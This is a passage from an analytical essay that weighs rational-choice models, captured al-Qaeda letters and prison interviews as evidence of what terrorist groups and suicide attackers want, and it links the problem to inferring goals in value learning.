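Branwen's *Terrorism Is Not About Terror* goes further than Abrahms. It argues that terrorists not only use a method that fails but also neglect versions of it that would do far more damage. Osama bin Laden said the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost al-Qaeda $500,000 and the United States more than $500 billion. An al-Qaeda magazine reported that a plot against cargo planes cost $4,200 in total. People who wanted to hurt the United States, and knew how cheaply they could do it, would surely try much more often. Branwen concludes that terrorism is about socialising or status, and not about politics at all.

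These prices leave out most of what an attack costs. The same essay quotes a price of $25 to $30 for a roadside bomb in 2006. But RAND researchers who studied the accounts of al-Qaeda in Iraq found one additional attack for every $2,700 that its administrators in Anbar province sent to local units. The group spent most of its money on members' pay, and it also supported the families of members who were dead or in prison. A large attack abroad also needs capable people whom the police are not already watching, and a group cannot simply buy more of them.

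Branwen also relays the explanation that groups spend so little on attacks because middlemen pocket some of the money. If so, the leaders may want more attacks than they get, and we could explain the shortage by their subordinates' greed without assuming a desire for companionship.

Status is a difficult goal to test because it can explain nearly anything. A spectacular attack makes a group famous, so a desire for status would explain the attack. Yet Branwen uses the scarcity of such attacks as evidence that terrorists want status or company instead of political results. If a cheap and devastating attack is available, someone who wants fame has as much reason to carry it out as someone who wants to defeat the United States.

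### Other reasons for failure

A political group may fail simply because its best option has poor odds. Suppose that winning is worth 100 to a group, and that a bombing campaign has a 4 per cent chance of success but does the group 2 units of harm whether or not it works. The expected gain is 4 − 2 = 2. If peaceful politics does the group no harm but has only a 1 per cent chance of success, its expected gain is 1, so bombing is the group's better option. The group would then fail 24 times out of 25 even if it had made no mistake and had no hidden goal.

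Failure therefore reveals little about the goal unless the observer knows how often a competent political group would succeed. Suppose an observer thinks a group is equally likely to want political change or fellowship, and assumes that a group devoted to fellowship never wins political change. If competent political groups win 4 per cent of the time, one more failed campaign raises the probability of fellowship from 50 per cent to only 51 per cent. If they win 34 per cent of the time, like the users of sanctions, it rises to 60 per cent. The conclusion depends mostly on the success rate the observer expects, and the observer cannot estimate that rate from a record of failures without assuming what the groups were trying to do.

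Groups may also misjudge their chances. *What Terrorists Really Want* rejects this explanation for groups that have lasted for decades, citing the political scientist James Fearon's argument that after a few years of war both sides should understand each other's strength and resolve. Fighting does reveal how strong an army is, but it is much less clear that anyone can learn from bombings whether the next one will bring a concession, because governments make concessions for many reasons and seldom admit which one mattered. People with a strong confirmation bias, like the simulated users who registered their failures as successes, might never learn this.

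If militants wrongly believed that terrorism works, they were not alone. Abrahms began his 2006 article by observing that most political scientists thought terrorism was an effective way to coerce governments, a view he set out to disprove. If scholars with databases and no stake in the result could believe this for years, militants could too. Abrahms later took up this explanation himself in *Why Terrorists Overestimate the Odds of Victory*, a 2012 article with Karolina Lula in *Perspectives on Terrorism*.

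An observer can mistake a success for a failure, too. In *Rethinking Terrorism as a Strategy of Provocation*, Klein takes up Abrahms's question of why groups use terrorism if it makes governments less accommodating. A group that wants a harsh response, perhaps because it expects repression to turn people against the government, would count an invasion or a wave of arrests as progress, while Abrahms would code the same events as no progress.

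Attacks on civilians may also result from leaders' poor control over members. *Why Groups Use Terrorism* (Abrahms, 2015) attributes such attacks to weak leadership. Lower-ranking members have more reason to attack civilians than their leaders do, and Abrahms reports that operatives become more likely to attack the population the further they travel from the leadership. On this account, the leaders may be politically minded and aware that killing civilians harms their cause. If they were restraining their followers, attacks on civilians may increase after a government kills them, and an observer who treated the group as a single demonstrator would wrongly conclude that its goals had changed.

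## Economic models of attackers and their organisations

Rational-choice models derive behaviour from a goal, whereas Abrahms inferred a goal from a record of failure. The modeller gives each person or group a goal, assumes that each chooses the best available action given what the others will do, and works out how they should behave. Both the goal and the planner are assumptions, so the model is evidence about real attackers only if it also predicts something that could turn out to be false, such as which recruits a group will pick when jobs are scarce.

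### Attacks as messages

Kydd and Walter, in *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006), treat terrorism as costly signalling. A costly signal is an act that requires more sacrifice than a bluffer would accept. Any group can threaten to kill thousands of people, so the threat alone convinces few, but an attack shows what the group can do and how much it is willing to lose. The players are the group, the government it opposes and the population it claims to represent or wants to control. Kydd and Walter identify five strategies, which differ in whose beliefs the group is trying to change.

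| Strategy | Audience | What the group wants the audience to believe | When it should work best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attrition | Enemy government | The group can go on inflicting heavy costs | The government cares little about the issue, cannot retaliate freely and tolerates few losses |
| Intimidation | Population | The group will punish disobedience and the state cannot stop it | The state is weak and the terrain is rough |
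| Provocation | Population | The government is brutal and people must resist it | The government will hit civilians, but not destroy the whole community |
| Spoiling | Enemy government | Moderates on the group's side will not keep a peace deal | The moderates look strong enough to stop the violence |
| Outbidding | Population | The group is more committed than its rivals | Several groups compete for the same supporters, who are unsure whom to trust |

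Kydd and Walter make the surprising and useful prediction that attacks spoil peace talks most easily when the moderates are strong, because a government that sees strong moderates fail to prevent an attack may conclude that they didn't want to. Kydd and Walter think Hamas's attacks were especially effective after Yasser Arafat's election victory in 1996, when he seemed to Israelis both popular and powerful.

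Together, though, the five strategies can explain almost any outcome. An observer can attribute an attack to attrition if the government gives way afterwards, or to provocation if it sends in the army. Kydd and Walter suggest that outbidding may explain attacks that seem to produce no real results, since their audience is at home. A group may also follow several strategies at once, as they think al-Qaeda did on 11 September 2001. To test the theory, an observer would have to identify the strategy before seeing the result.

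Kydd and Walter, like Pape, separate the volunteer's motives from the organisation's goals, which they take to be usually political. By their own coding, 31 of the 42 groups on the US government's list in 2005 wanted to replace a regime and 19 wanted territory, and some wanted both. They reject the view that some groups have become businesses that keep a political programme for show, on the ground that all organisations seek money and power to further their political objectives. Abrahms disputes a claim close to this one, so their model cannot be evidence against him.

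### When provocation pays

Lake (2002), in *Rational Extremism*, considers groups whose aims are so unpopular, and whose power is so small, that no government would offer them a deal they could accept. He borrows a standard model of bargaining, in which the disputed good runs from 0, where the government keeps everything, to 1, where the group gets everything. Let *q* be the share that the group could expect from a fight today, and *b* the cost of that fight to the government. The government would rather concede anything up to *q* + *b* than fight. Now suppose that an attack costs the group *a*, but provokes retaliation that drives moderates to its side and raises its expected share in a later contest to *p*. The attack pays if

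*p* > *q* + *b* + *a*.

If *q* is 0.10 and *b* is 0.05, the best deal available today is 0.15. An attack that costs 0.02 is then worthwhile to the group if the backlash raises the group's expected share above 0.17. The group's goal is still political, even though the attack itself wins no concession.

Lake counts the terrorists' losses from 11 September as nineteen deaths, and concludes that even a small gain in power could justify them. This leaves out the retaliation the strategy is meant to provoke. Kydd and Walter point out that in 2001 the Taliban, al-Qaeda's hosts, had nearly eliminated armed resistance in northern Afghanistan, and that their opponents then defeated them with American help. If *a* includes the loss of a friendly government and a safe base, the attack may have done al-Qaeda more harm than good.

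Retaliation can help the group that provoked it. Kydd and Walter cite a report by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, which found that the invasion of Iraq gave a major boost to al-Qaeda's recruitment and fundraising. But this effect does not show what al-Qaeda had intended. Osama bin Laden boasted that the American administration was easy to provoke, but only in November 2004, when he already knew how it had reacted. Lake calls his own account of bin Laden's intentions "somewhat speculative".

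### Do tactics reveal aims?

*Do the Means Match the Ends?* (Talibova and Wayne, 2017) derives predictions about tactics from two of the five strategies, attrition and provocation. A government might grant a limited demand, such as a change of policy or more autonomy, to stop the attacks. Groups with limited aims should therefore choose attrition, with frequent attacks on the public using cheap weapons. A government is unlikely to give up half its territory or its own existence to stop the attacks. Groups with what Talibova and Wayne call maximalist aims, such as independence, a new regime, a social revolution or an empire, should therefore choose provocation, with rarer and more spectacular attacks on government targets.

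They tested this on 69,540 attacks by 600 groups between 1970 and 2015, controlling for each group's ideology, size and age, among other things. For maximalist groups, the odds that an attack was on a government target were 33 per cent higher, and the odds that it involved explosives, fire or another "sensational" weapon were 27 per cent higher. Their attacks also killed or wounded about 1.2 more people on average. Contrary to the prediction, the two kinds of group did not differ significantly in how often they attacked.

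These differences are too small to reveal much about a particular group. Before controls, government targets made up 73 per cent of attacks by maximalist groups and 62 per cent of attacks by groups with limited aims, although Talibova and Wayne had expected the latter to prefer attacking the public. An observer who starts with even odds and sees one attack on a police station should raise the probability of maximalist aims only to 54 per cent. The comparison also counts attacks instead of groups, and one group carried out 5,314 of them, so a few very active organisations could account for much of the difference.

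Talibova and Wayne offered two versions of their prediction about casualties, one for each direction, so one would be right whichever kind of group turned out to be deadlier. They suggest that their prediction about frequency may have failed because the statistical model was poor. The Tamil Tigers, one of their opening examples, are an awkward choice for a group that concentrated on the public, because they wanted independence, which counts as maximalist.

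A group's choice of targets may depend more on whom it wants to impress. *Twisting Arms and Sending Messages* finds that rebels in civil wars tend to attack official targets if they have a broad audience, and more often attack undefended civilians if their audience is sectarian. Two groups with the same aim could therefore choose different victims because they depend on different supporters.

### Recruits and the job market

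Suicide attackers cannot spend a wage after the attack, so economists who treat the attack as a choice have to include some reward that comes before death or outlasts it. The usual rewards are honour, a place in paradise, money for relatives and a better future for the community. Cowen adds the excitement of taking part in a spectacle.

We cannot tell from a recruit's choice to volunteer which of these rewards mattered to him. Suppose he values the rest of his life at 100. If he volunteers and is choosing rationally, then honour, paradise and the payment to his family must together be worth more than 100 to him, but his choice is consistent with any division of that value among the three. An observer could learn more if the organisation halved the payment. If volunteers then stayed away, the money had mattered to at least some of them.

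Educated suicide attackers are harder to explain, because a person who plans to die has little reason to study first. Azam (2010), in *Why Suicide-Terrorists Get Educated, and What to Do About It*, models students who choose whether to study while knowing that they might later die in an attack and lose what they invested in their education. For example, if a degree costs 20 and adds 50 to the value of a student's later life, a student with a 10 per cent chance of dying in an attack still has an expected gain of 0.9 × 50 − 20 = 25 from studying. The model also describes how economic development and repression might reduce terrorism.

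The political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita considered what volunteers give up, an approach that doesn't depend on knowing the reward. When jobs are plentiful, able people take them, and mostly people with poor prospects volunteer. In a recession some able people volunteer too, and leaders who need only a few attackers can choose the best. Unemployment should therefore improve the quality of attackers even if the number of attacks stays the same. This prediction assumes that there are more volunteers than missions, and field research found that Hamas had trouble choosing among its many candidates.

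Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, in *Economic Conditions and the Quality of Suicide Terrorism* (2012), tested this prediction on 157 Palestinian suicide attackers from September 2000 to December 2006, a period that covers the second intifada. The sample includes 39 who were stopped by Israeli forces or otherwise failed, so it does not exclude incompetent attackers. Thirty-one of the 157 (20 per cent) had attended university or a similar institution, compared with 8 per cent of the Palestinian population. The attackers' average age was 21. Three-quarters of them attacked towns of more than 50,000 people, although fewer than a tenth of Israeli towns are that large.

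Benmelech and colleagues compared each attacker with economic conditions in the attacker's home district three months earlier. Their definition of unemployment includes people who were not looking for work. In the analysis they prefer, a rise of one percentage point in unemployment had these effects:

- The next attacker was 1.4 points more likely to have some higher education.
- The attacker was 0.6 points more likely to be over 20, and 0.8 points more likely to have been involved in militant activity before.
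- The target was 2.3 points more likely to be a large town, but not clearly more likely to be a regional capital.

They found no consistent effect on the number of casualties, and none on the number of attacks after allowing for year-to-year changes. Better recruits did not clearly make attacks more successful. But Benmelech and Berrebi had found in 2007 that older, better-educated and more experienced attackers killed more people and were less likely to fail when organisations sent them against important targets.

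These results are good evidence that leaders picked capable people when they could and used them where they would do the most damage. Leaders who valued their members' company above all else would have had a reason to keep the experienced ones at home. However, damage can help to coerce a government, take revenge or gain prestige, so how the leaders chose attackers does not show which of these they wanted.

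The results are weaker evidence of why anyone volunteered. A few bad months reduce lifetime earnings only slightly, so lost wages alone are unlikely to persuade a graduate to die. Benmelech and colleagues mention a simpler possibility, that unemployed people spend more time with friends in places such as mosques, where recruiters can find them. Hardship may also make educated people angrier. Any of these would give the leaders more good candidates.

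### Clubs that keep out defectors

Berman and Laitin (2008), in *Religion, Terrorism and Public Goods*, look to organisation rather than theology to explain why radical religious groups such as Hamas, Hezbollah and the Taliban are so deadly. The leaders need members who will not betray them, because a single informer can ruin an operation. The members want services that the state does not provide, such as schools and clinics. The group acts as a club, offering these services only to people who first make a sacrifice.

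The sacrifice deters people who have good opportunities elsewhere. Suppose the services are worth 10 to any family, and the group requires years of religious study in place of ordinary schooling. Someone with few other opportunities loses 4 by this, while someone who could do well elsewhere loses 12. Only the first will join. That person also has less to gain by leaving, and so has less reason to sell the group's secrets. The group can therefore be more dangerous even if its members are no more devout or willing to die than anyone else. Berman and Laitin find support for this in data on how many people different groups kill.

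Benmelech and colleagues' data allow a sharper comparison between two Islamist groups that used suicide attacks, Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Only Hamas provided social services, which are worth more when people are out of work, so a recession should strengthen Hamas and not Islamic Jihad. When unemployment rose by one percentage point, the probability that an attacker came from Hamas rose by 4 points. The probability fell by 2.9 points for Islamic Jihad, though this estimate is less certain, and by 1.1 points for Fatah, the largely secular party that led the Palestinian Authority. The difference between the two Islamist groups suggests that religion alone does not explain the attacks.

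The three figures are changes in shares and must add up to zero, so Hamas's share could have grown partly because Islamic Jihad was attacking less. With only three organisations, other differences between Hamas and Islamic Jihad could also explain the result. Even so, the club model predicted a difference that a theory based on belief would not have predicted.

### Competing for supporters

Bloom's account of outbidding gives supporters a more active role. Kydd and Walter explain why the public might reward the more violent group. A hard-line representative may get a better deal from the enemy by rejecting poor offers, and violence may reassure people that the group will not sell out once in office. The model predicts more attacks where several groups compete for the same supporters.

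The evidence that groups use violence to compete with their rivals is mixed. Peru's Shining Path, a Maoist group, took up arms in 1980 when other left-wing parties were turning to elections, and Kydd and Walter think it did so to set itself apart from them. During the second intifada, all three main Palestinian factions sent suicide attackers, with 61 from groups linked to Hamas, 49 from groups linked to Fatah and 46 from Islamic Jihad. They may have been competing, but they were also fighting the same enemy in the same years, which could have produced the same pattern. The Tamil Tigers are a counterexample, since they carried out most of their suicide attacks after crushing their main Tamil rivals.

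Benmelech and colleagues' results do not fit outbidding especially well either. They found that Hamas carried out a larger share of the attacks in hard times, but they found no clear rise in the total. If the factions had been matching one another, more attacks by Hamas should have led to more by its rivals, and so to more overall.

### A campaign that works for its supporters

Coe, Schram and Yoo (2024), in *Terrorism Works, for Its Supporters*, go further than Bloom and treat the supporters as the main political actor. The supporters use the group somewhat as a government uses an army, and they can get what they want even if the group never comes near its own goal.

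The model has three players: a government, a terrorist group and the group's supporters. Each has a preferred policy on a single scale, and the group wants a bigger change than its supporters do. In every period the government sets a policy, the supporters decide how much money, shelter and praise to give the group, and the group decides whether to attack. The group values this support but receives it only by attacking. An attack hurts everyone, and might bring the group to power and let it impose its own policy permanently.

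Suppose that the government's ideal policy is 0, the supporters' is 1 and the group's is 5, and that each player loses 1 per period for every unit between the policy and its ideal. With a discount factor of 0.9, a gain of 1 in every period, starting with the next, is worth 9 today. The supporters threaten to back one round of attacks if the government refuses to set the policy at 1, and those attacks would give the group a 1 per cent chance of taking power.

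The supporters do not want the group to win, because its policy would leave them 4 units from their ideal, whereas a government that conceded nothing would leave them only 1 unit away. The difference is worth 30 over all periods, so a 1 per cent risk of the group winning lowers their expected payoff by 0.3. But the 99 per cent chance that the government survives and returns to the policy they want raises it by 0.99 × 9 = 8.91. They will therefore carry out the threat if the support and the government's reprisals together lower their payoff by less than 8.61.

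The government gains 0.99 on average by refusing to concede for one period. If the attack does 1 unit of damage, and a 1 per cent risk of ending up with the group's policy adds 0.4 to the loss, the government loses more than it gains by refusing, so it concedes. An observer who compared the final policy of 1 with the group's goal of 5 would record a failure.

An extreme group can even suit moderate supporters better than a moderate one. It has more to gain from power, so it needs less support to be willing to fight, and the government fears its victory more. In the basic model, everyone knows everyone else's preferences, and the government concedes before any attack. Coe and colleagues show that attacks can occur when the players are uncertain about one another.

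Coe and colleagues tested the model on Hamas and the Provisional IRA, the Irish republican group that fought British rule in Northern Ireland from 1969. In both cases, polls recorded the supporters' goals separately from the violence. In October 2003, during some of the worst fighting, 76 per cent of Palestinians gave two states or a single state agreed by both sides as their first preference, and 21 per cent preferred Palestinian rule over both peoples. They predicted that Israeli concessions would meet the public's wishes rather than Hamas's, and that violence and support for it would then fall.

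| | Peace process (September 1993 – July 2000) | Second intifada (August 2000 – January 2005) | Withdrawal from Gaza (February – December 2005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palestinians who supported attacks on Israeli civilians | 29% | 53% | 41% |
| Israeli deaths per year | 43 | 190 | 51 |
| Rocket attacks per year | 0 | 890 | 490 |

Israel also built a barrier around much of the West Bank during these years, which could have reduced deaths without any change in what Palestinians wanted. But the barrier would not have stopped rockets from Gaza, and these fell by more than two-thirds from their peak in 2004. The polls also suggest that people reasoned much as the model assumes. In a September 2005 poll, 57 per cent of Palestinians gave attacks as the most important reason for Israel's withdrawal from Gaza, and 86 per cent expected Israel to reoccupy Gaza or launch a large operation there if the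 rockets continued.

Hamas won its first national majority in January 2006, a few months after the withdrawal. Support for the organisation had not fallen, even though support for its attacks had. Coe and colleagues use approval of violence as a proxy for money, recruits and shelter, but the election is a reason to doubt that approval always rises and falls with these resources.

The Irish evidence has a similar strength but a larger gap. Only 46 per cent of Northern Ireland's Catholics considered British withdrawal an essential part of a settlement, ranking it ninth of 16 possible elements. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 gave them the reforms that most of them did consider essential, but left Northern Ireland in the United Kingdom. Republican groups killed about 60 people a year from the late 1970s to 1993, and fewer than ten a year from 1999. But the IRA called a ceasefire in 1994, so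 the violence began to fall before the main concession. To show that support for violence fell, Coe and colleagues also have to compare answers to different questions from surveys twenty years apart.

They chose these two cases because good polls existed, and two cases cannot show how often the model applies. They also acknowledge that both groups carried out unpopular attacks to wreck peace agreements, and that in doing so the groups were plainly not serving their supporters. Still, the model explains how a group can fail for decades and keep its backing, so failure is weaker evidence of a hidden goal. The model doesn't show what the members want, because the support they enjoy can include pay, status and comradeship.

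### Three claims inside "rational"

The economist Bryan Caplan divides the claim that terrorists are rational into three: they respond to incentives, doing less of something as its drawbacks increase; they pursue their own narrow interests; and they have rational expectations, so their beliefs contain no systematic errors. One of these can be true of a person without the others. A mother who runs into a burning house for her child is acting unselfishly, but she may judge the danger correctly and would stay outside if the child were already safe.

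Caplan argues that typical sympathisers differ only slightly from the self-interested, well-informed person of economics textbooks. In his view, active terrorists arguably depart from both narrow self-interest and rational expectations, and suicide attackers probably do. He still thinks that terrorists respond to incentives and that deterrence can work, but he also thinks that mistaken beliefs leave more room for persuasion and appeasement.

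In value-learning terms, the claim about self-interest concerns the reward function and the claim about beliefs concerns the planner. The two are hard to separate for a suicide attacker, because the same attack could come from a man who is certain he will wake in paradise and is acting selfishly on a false belief, or from a man who expects nothing after death and is giving up his life for his people with an accurate idea of what it will achieve. Caplan's verdict that both claims are probably false of such attackers therefore needs evidence about their beliefs and mental state as well as their acts.

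Caplan's weakest claim, that attackers respond to incentives, is the easiest to support with data, but it rules out few goals. A man who expects paradise and a man who is dying for his people would both be less likely to attack if the police guarded the target better and the mission seemed certain to fail.

### Can rational choice explain anything?

Critics object that these models can explain any act if the theorist may add any term to the goal. The theorist can say that a wealthy student who blows himself up wanted honour, that he wanted excitement if nobody honours him, or that he was doing his duty if he was calm. Each new term makes the attack the best choice available, much as the greedy degenerate pair rewards whatever the demonstrator does. The same objection applies to Cowen's idea about spectacle unless it leads to a prediction, such as that recruits will lose interest when newspapers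 stop printing pictures of attacks.

A defender can reply that in a good model, the theorist fixes the goal first, predicts what will happen when costs or opportunities change, and then checks the prediction. If the prediction holds, the goal has passed a test it could have failed. This assumes that the planner stays the same when circumstances change, since otherwise anyone could explain away a failed prediction by adding a new kind of error. The test also helps only if rival goals lead to different predictions.

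By that standard, Bueno de Mesquita's model of recruitment has done best. He published it in 2005 with a specific prediction about unemployment, and most of that prediction held in data that Benmelech and colleagues analysed later. The assumption that passed the test was that leaders want capable attackers, which is a rather modest goal. The club model also passed a test when Hamas and Islamic Jihad responded differently to the same recession, though that result is easier to doubt because it involves so few groups.

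Coe and colleagues' model deserves partial credit. Its great advantage is that the supporters' goals come from polls, so they did not have to be inferred from the bombings they were supposed to explain. But the concessions and the fall in violence had already happened when Coe and colleagues wrote down their predictions, and the order of events in Northern Ireland does not support the model.

The evidence for the five strategies is weaker. Talibova and Wayne's predictions about targets and weapons received weak support, and their prediction about frequency failed. Some cases support outbidding and others count against it. Lake explains why a political group might welcome retaliation, but he offers no test to distinguish a group that planned for it from one that merely benefited from it.

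Models of honour and the afterlife have the least support of this kind. A change in payments to families would fairly test whether money matters, provided the organisation did not change its recruiting at the same time. Nobody can vary the rewards of paradise, so researchers have to find out whether attackers believed they would receive them.

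## Captured documents, interviews and psychological tests

Recruits who attack to reach paradise, and leaders who order bombings to win concessions, must believe that the attacks will achieve those goals. Researchers can look for such beliefs in what militants write to one another and tell interviewers. In the invented case of the group that always attacks, a memo with an estimated success rate of 50 per cent for attacks would suggest that the leaders had misjudged the politics rather than bombed for fellowship. A record of why they had turned down talks would help even more.

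Writing and speaking are behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to them as it does to everything else an agent does. Any goal is compatible with any testimony if the planner is dishonest or self-deceived in the right way. Testimony therefore helps an observer infer goals only if the observer assumes something about when people tell the truth.

Suppose an observer thinks a leader is equally likely to believe falsely that attacks work or to want fellowship. If both kinds of leader would say in public that attacks work, hearing one say it doesn't change the observer's estimate. If leaders with the false belief would write this in a private letter 80 per cent of the time, and leaders who wanted fellowship only 20 per cent of the time, one such letter raises the probability of the false belief to 80 per cent. That increase comes entirely from the two percentages, which the observer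 had to assume.

### What al-Qaeda's leaders wrote to one another

American forces took thousands of items when they killed Osama bin Laden in Abbottabad, Pakistan, in May 2011. *Letters from Abbottabad* (Lahoud, Caudill and colleagues, 2012) studies the 17 documents that the US government had released by 2012, all letters or drafts from September 2006 to April 2011.

Bin Laden publicly denounced Muslim rulers and their Western backers, but his private letters were mostly about Muslims killed by other jihadis. He urged allied groups to stop attacks at home that killed Muslim civilians and to concentrate on the United States, "our desired goal". In 2010 he planned a statement that would admit past mistakes and win back Muslims who had lost trust in the jihadis. So the letters support what he said publicly about his main enemy, but show a quarrel over tactics that he kept out of his speeches.

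The quarrel involved most of the groups that used al-Qaeda's name or fought alongside it. Two senior leaders threatened the Pakistani Taliban with public measures unless it reformed. Another letter warned the Yemeni branch not to declare an Islamic state. Bin Laden refused a formal union with the Somali group al-Shabab, partly because he feared it would keep foreign aid and investment out of Somalia. According to RealClearWorld's *Bin Laden's Catastrophic Success* (2021), his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, complained to him about the Iraqi branch's attacks on Shiites and Christians, asking, "Are the brothers not content with the number of their current enemies?"

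An observer who treated al-Qaeda as a single demonstrator would have misjudged its goals. The bombings in Iraq suggested that its leaders wanted a war between Sunnis and Shiites, but Zawahiri was privately asking for the attacks to stop. Lahoud and colleagues conclude that bin Laden had little control over the affiliates. They also warn that nobody can be sure his letters arrived, so some commanders may have ignored his advice and others may never have seen it.

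It is harder to tell why he objected to the killing of Muslims. He thought that commanders were abusing a rule of Islamic law that permits civilian deaths only in special circumstances, and he also complained that such deaths cost the movement popular support. He could have written this out of religious scruple or because he was running short of supporters. Private letters avoid some of the distortions of propaganda, but he was trying to persuade people he could not command, so he had reason to use whatever arguments they might accept.

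The Arab revolts of 2011 gave bin Laden a new option, and his response is better evidence of his goals. In April, shortly before his death, he called the revolts a "formidable event". He wanted al-Qaeda to turn to media work and religious guidance in the Arab world, encouraging more people to rebel and warning them against "half solutions" such as forming political parties. He wanted the fighting in Afghanistan to continue. Once crowds were overthrowing the Arab rulers, someone who wanted those rulers gone would have much more reason to change methods than someone who valued the fight for itself.

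His refusal of half solutions was not new either. Al-Qaeda's internal by-laws, held in the US military's Harmony database of captured documents, rule out compromise with secular parties in similar words. On this point, at least, al-Qaeda's aims look steadier than the shifting platforms Abrahms describes.

The papers are also relevant to Lake's theory that al-Qaeda attacked the United States in 2001 to provoke retaliation. According to Lahoud (2021), in *Bin Laden’s Catastrophic Success*, bin Laden instead believed that a "decisive blow" would make the United States withdraw its forces from Muslim-majority countries, leaving jihadis to fight the local autocrats on equal terms. Diplomatic Courier's *The legacy of al-Qaida and Usama bin Laden from his own papers*, a review of Lahoud's later book on some 6,000 pages from Abbottabad, also reports that he failed to foresee the American response.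 If these accounts are right, bin Laden had a political goal and a disastrously mistaken belief about how to reach it.

The evidence that bin Laden expected an American withdrawal is fairly believable because it makes him look foolish. The papers come from a house that American forces raided almost ten years after the September 11 attacks, so he could have revised his story in hindsight. But if he had, he would more likely have claimed that he wanted the invasions all along, as his public boast in 2004 implied.

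He doesn't seem to have given up the belief entirely. In 2011 he held that the fighting in Afghanistan had weakened the United States and so freed Muslims elsewhere to revolt. This view may be partly right, but it also allowed him to count revolts that al-Qaeda had not led as a success for its method.

Intelligence officials choose which documents to release, and researchers have no say. Lahoud and colleagues compared their task to judging a jacket from one sleeve. Far more has been released since, and War Room (2023) puts the archive that Lahoud's team later sorted through at 97,000 files. Even so, the reviewer in The Friday Times' *Inside the mind of Osama bin Laden* asks how much the unreleased files would change our understanding of him, and whether the CIA might have altered the released ones. Lahoud replied that a forger would surely have started with the letters in which bin Laden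 worries about civilian casualties. That is a good answer to the charge of forgery, but officials could still mislead readers by withholding genuine letters that did not suit them.

Some captured papers concern ordinary recruits. *Making Palestinian “Martyrdom Operations”/“Suicide Attacks”* (Merari, Fighel and colleagues, 2009) cites Joseph Felter and Brian Fishman's study of records from Sinjar, in Iraq, about foreigners who joined al-Qaeda there. Only 18 per cent of those recruited by a relative volunteered for suicide missions. Among those who came through an acquaintance, a neighbour, an activist or the internet, the share ranged from 58 to 100 per cent, depending on the route. The records do not include the recruits' reasons. Relatives may have steered them towards safer work, or people with close family in the movement may have had more to lose.

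### Interviews with people who did not die

Between 2002 and 2005, Merari and colleagues interviewed, in Arabic, 15 Palestinians who had set out or agreed to become suicide attackers and 14 organisers of such attacks. They compared the answers with indictments and court verdicts covering 61 candidates whom these organisers had prepared. This let them detect false answers, which is unusual in research on motives.

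| | Would-be attackers | Organisers | Court records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did recruiters approach candidates? | 7 of 15 said a recruiter had approached them | Three-quarters of those who answered said all candidates had volunteered | Recruiters approached 46% of candidates in the 35 clear cases |
| Did candidates hesitate? | Two-thirds said they had | All said it was rare or never happened | 36% of the 61 candidates abandoned the mission |
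| Who wrote the farewell statement? | All but one said the organisers | Most said the candidate took part | Not covered |

The organisers were frank about many things, including choosing crowds of civilians as targets. Nine of the 14 admitted that they would not carry out a suicide attack themselves. Their answers departed from the records where the truth would have made them look like manipulators of the young. An observer can therefore judge each answer separately by asking how much it would harm the person giving it. Checking answers against court records has limits, since the records may partly repeat what the same prisoners told their interrogators. It also works only for facts that someone wrote down, which excludes what an attacker hoped for when he put on the belt.

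The answers about farewell statements cast doubt on those statements as evidence of attackers' own motives. Militant groups film candidates reading a last testament, but if the organisers write the text, it gives the organisers' reasons rather than the candidate's. The organisers described the films mainly as propaganda, and five added that filming helps to bind the candidate to the mission. INSS's *Female Suicide Bombers* (2017) likewise values prison interviews with women who did not complete their attacks as a corrective to the publicity around women who did.

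When asked about their own motives, all 15 would-be attackers gave more than one. Nine rated the Israeli occupation as a very strong influence, seven the wish to reach paradise, five religious belief more generally and five personal revenge. The organisers mostly agreed that nationalism came first and that religion reinforced it.

Economic models don't determine how much of an attacker's motivation comes from paradise, honour or other rewards, and these ratings are the closest available evidence. But the interviewers read out a list of possible motives after an open question, and people can easily agree to several items on a list. A high rating also doesn't show that the person would have stayed at home without that motive. Islam forbids suicide as an escape from personal troubles, while many Palestinians honoured death in the national struggle, so a prisoner who was simply tired of life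 had every reason to talk about the occupation instead. An admission that he wanted to die therefore deserves more weight than a denial.

The stories are more revealing than the ratings. A young man whom the researchers call Majed was arranging to study abroad when a local Hamas commander asked him to carry out an attack. He "did not know how to say no", so he agreed and hoped to leave the country before his turn came. He was arrested before either happened. Another man, Salah, told a Fatah commander that he did not want to die. His recruiter kept taking him for evening walks, mentioned $25,000 for his family and arranged more meetings until Salah gave in.

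Even if we trust these accounts completely, they do not show what the two men wanted. The two may have valued the approval of the men who asked them and acted on that, or they may have wanted to live and been too timid to act on it. Most people would choose the second explanation for Majed, who had a plan to escape. But his testimony fits both, so that choice depends on an assumption about what counts as a weakness.

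The stories do show what would have changed the outcome. One candidate turned back after he and his guide could not find a taxi to Tel Aviv. A curfew stranded two others in a mosque, where they started talking and decided to go home. In *New study delves inside suicide bombers* (2010), Merari says that any obstacle on the way raises the chance of a change of mind, because hesitant people need an excuse that preserves their self-respect. The court records fit this picture of reluctant recruits. *Do Suicide Terrorists Have Personality Problems?* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2010) cites figures from Merari's book *Driven to Death* showing that 56 per cent of the candidates whom an organisation had approached dropped out, compared with 16 per cent of volunteers.

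The interviews also help show whose goal an attack serves. All the organisers said the local command chose the time and target. They attributed the frequency of attacks to explosives, candidates and access, though half also mentioned the need to respond to Israeli actions. This weakens the case for reading a political message into the date of a single bombing. It has less effect on Pape's evidence about pauses in whole campaigns, because national leaders did set general policy. All five Hamas organisers and four of the five from Islamic Jihad said they would have stopped if their political leaders had told them to, but three of the four from Fatah said they would not.

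Almost all the organisers preferred recruits who were not already members, because Israeli intelligence was less likely to know them. Abrahms took a similar preference as a clue to why attackers often seem uninterested in politics, but the organisers' reason was operational, and eight of the 15 would-be attackers already had ties to the group that sent them.

### Testing for personality and suicidal wishes

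Merari's team also gave psychological tests to the 15 would-be attackers and to 12 militants in prison for other offences. The two groups were similar in age, education, marital status, organisation and time spent in jail. Each person made up stories about ambiguous pictures, drew a house, a tree and a person, completed part of a personality questionnaire and talked to a clinical psychologist who spoke Arabic. McCauley and Moskalenko summarise the results.

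| | Would-be suicide attackers (15) | Other militants (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidant-dependent personality | 60% | 17% |
| Depressive symptoms | 53% | 8% |
| Suicidal tendencies | 40% | 0% |
| Impulsive and unstable tendencies | 27% | 67% |
| Psychopathic tendencies | 0% | 25% |

Roughly speaking, an avoidant-dependent person dreads embarrassment and lets others make decisions, which describes Majed fairly well. The study's main strength is its comparison with other militants, which Pape's list of attacks lacked.

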